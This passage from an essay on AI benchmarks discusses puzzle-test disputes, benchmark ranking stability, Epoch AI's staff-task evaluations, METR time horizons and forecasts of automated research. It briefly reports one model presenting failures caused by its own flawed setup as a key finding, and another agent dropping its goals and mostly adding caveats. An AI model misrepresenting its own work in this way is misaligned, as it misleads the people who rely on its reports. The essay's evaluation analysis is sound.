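An altered test can also have faults. In June 2025 another Apple team, led by Parshin Shojaee, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that reason at length before answering. The team used puzzles whose difficulty it could raise step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. They also reasoned less as they approached that size, although they had room to reason more. Many readers took the paper as proof that the models could not really reason.

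Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as its first author. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The reply noted that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had marked the models as failing. Lawsen also objected that the models had to write out every move within an output limit. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, they could write one for 15 disks.

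Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. If each move takes about seven tokens, 15 disks need about 230,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. But 10 disks need only about 7,000, so the limit can't by itself explain the failures there. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves also changes the task, because a person can know the method and still lose track of the disks.

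A third paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reran the puzzles. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The reported river-crossing failure therefore came largely from the test, while the Tower of Hanoi failure was at least partly real.

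Even a real collapse in accuracy on longer puzzles can come from a small error rate. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999. It completes all 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time, the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves of the 15-disk puzzle almost never. A graph of these results would seem to show an ability that suddenly runs out, although the error rate per move never changed. A person working on paper would probably fail too, which wouldn't show that people can't reason.

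### Rankings that carry over

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied how they managed to drive progress anyway, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he explains that they are mainly useful for ranking models. Models' absolute scores often fail to carry over to a new test, but their ranking often stays the same.

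The ImageNet replication fits this well. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt went further in *ImageNot* (2024), building an image dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in most other ways. They retrained the main model designs developed for ImageNet, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Rankings of language models are less stable, partly because some developers have prepared their models for a given test more than others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks. This method measures what a model could do after preparation, which isn't necessarily what a customer gets.

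Models can also keep the same order on an altered test while their standing relative to people changes. Suppose model A scores 90% on a test, a group of people scores 88%, and model B scores 85%. On a new version, both models score 12 points lower and the people score the same. Model A still beats model B, 78% to 73%, but the people now outscore both by at least 10 points.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) trained five people to sort ImageNet pictures and found that they did about equally well on the old and new sets. A claim that machines had overtaken people might therefore have been true only of the old pictures.

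### Epoch AI's own work

Two models that rank almost equally on benchmarks can differ in how well they do real work. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly. An Epoch AI essay describes an earlier attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to get the best agents of the time to do parts of his job, and they failed every task. By October 2026 the project had grown to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

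Epoch AI grades each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. For a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report with that mistake might meet most of the requirements and still be worthless.

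The November round tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks and Fable 82%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. But two Claude models matched a contractor's work on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

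The 17-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The tasks also come from one organisation that writes reports about AI, so another employer might find a smaller gap or find that the other model scores higher.

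The finding that no model met the standard on any task also needs caution, because it depends on which tasks Epoch AI kept. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task was a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but if a test drops each task once a model can do it, the results will keep showing that models can do none. Humanity's Last Exam had a similar problem because its organisers kept only the questions that models failed.

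### Freelance projects and unpublished research

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI, these are real projects, whereas experts devised the tasks in GDPval. Human evaluators compare a model's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, in stronger harnesses than before. The best success rate had risen about sixfold, but the top model still failed on about five projects in six.

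Research is harder to judge, because nobody has a finished version to compare it with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a conference but were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

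The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after trials on small or artificial datasets. It also gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, even though it ended each project with more than half its model budget unspent. The AI reviewers it consulted over dozens of rounds of revision never recommended acceptance, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

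The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness probably wasn't the main cause. Both models are now out of date, so the result is weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

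### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises each model by the length of the tasks it can complete. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, METR first times people with suitable expertise on each task, then has AI agents try the same tasks. The first set had 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. In early 2025, models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours.

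The researchers then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives 50%. A horizon of 27 hours means that the model should complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The model may need much more or less time than that.

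The table shows the predictions for a 27-hour horizon, with β set at 0.6 for illustration.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 108 hours | 23% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2% |

The 50% threshold is a convention, and most employers would want a higher success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the original study, found that horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those at 50%, as in the table. It also found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

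Progress has since sped up. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It also estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

The exact horizons are uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. Long tasks are also scarce and expensive to time. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's early 2026 set had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest (METR, 2026). METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12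 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The trend in time horizons has held up better than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This resembles Hardt's point about rankings, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how they compare.

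Doublings of an AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Extending the line to superintelligence

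If the trend continued at one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or around September 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take until the middle of 2030. An 80% horizon, starting from 5.4 hours and growing at the faster rate, would reach 2,000 hours around June 2029.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a nearer milestone in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by AI models under researchers' direction. They say people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which the faster trend would reach at 50% success in about six months. Because the report set this milestone before any model reached it,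 passing it would be fairer evidence than success on a task chosen afterwards.

Inferring from progress on long software tasks that superintelligence is approaching requires several further assumptions. One is that the growth in task length will continue, which the past trend cannot establish. Growth may even speed up. METR (2026) considers it a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. But forecasts are very sensitive to how much faster, and there is little data on that.

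The skill also has to carry over to other kinds of work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If computer use by sight is improving as fast as software skill, it would reach today's software horizons in about two years, since a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings. That rate of improvement has to be measured separately.

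Extrapolating from METR's tasks to longer ones also assumes that the longer tasks are of the same kind. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve colleagues, changing instructions and feedback from a manager. The note leaves open whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual supervision, or do the whole job alone, because none of the tasks involved interacting with a person.

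The measure also doesn't extend to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Its unit is the time a skilled person needs for a task, so it can't directly rate tasks that no person can do. A model that completed every year-long task a competent engineer can do would be very useful, but it might still be worse than the best engineers at the problems only they can solve. Showing that it surpassed them would require a separate comparison with those engineers, or evidence such as solutions to famous open problems in mathematics.

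### Whether the gap will close

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that results on verifiable tasks show how soon AI could automate AI research. One plausible reason for the gap, given earlier for mathematics, is that developers can more easily train models on work a program can check than on tasks like choosing a research direction.

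METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. Models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and found to be of no use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on the coding and optimisation tasks.

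*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the time horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. Naam says OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. The comparison is rough because it uses horizons inferred from scores on Epoch AI's index, not ones METR measured. Still, slower growth on real work would undermine the reply that every gap is only a couple of years wide.

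There is strong evidence that a gap exists but weaker evidence that it is growing. The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two projects at one point in time, and success rates on some other open-ended tasks, such as freelance work, have risen fast. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Whether the gap grows can also depend on how it is measured. If success on checkable tasks goes from 50% to 90% while success on freelance projects goes from 2.5% to 15.8%, the gap in percentage points widens, even though the freelance rate has grown about sixfold and the rate on checkable tasks has less than doubled.

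Other researchers expect AI to take over AI research soon. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says AI is already much better at this research than he had realised and is improving faster. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI might be making the company's progress about twice as fast. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

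In a smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Better models can evidently make people faster at a real research task, but this task falls on the verifiable side of the gap because its result can be timed.

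Davidson also distinguishes faster research from the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Better models supply more research labour, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could slow progress however many AI researchers there are. He considers an explosion more likely than he once did, but "far from inevitable".

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Those who expect the gap to close should predict that the original authors will soon start accepting the agents' papers. If the agents' time horizons double several more times and their engineering remains sound, but the original authors still reject their papers, Kapoor and his co-authors will have a much stronger case.
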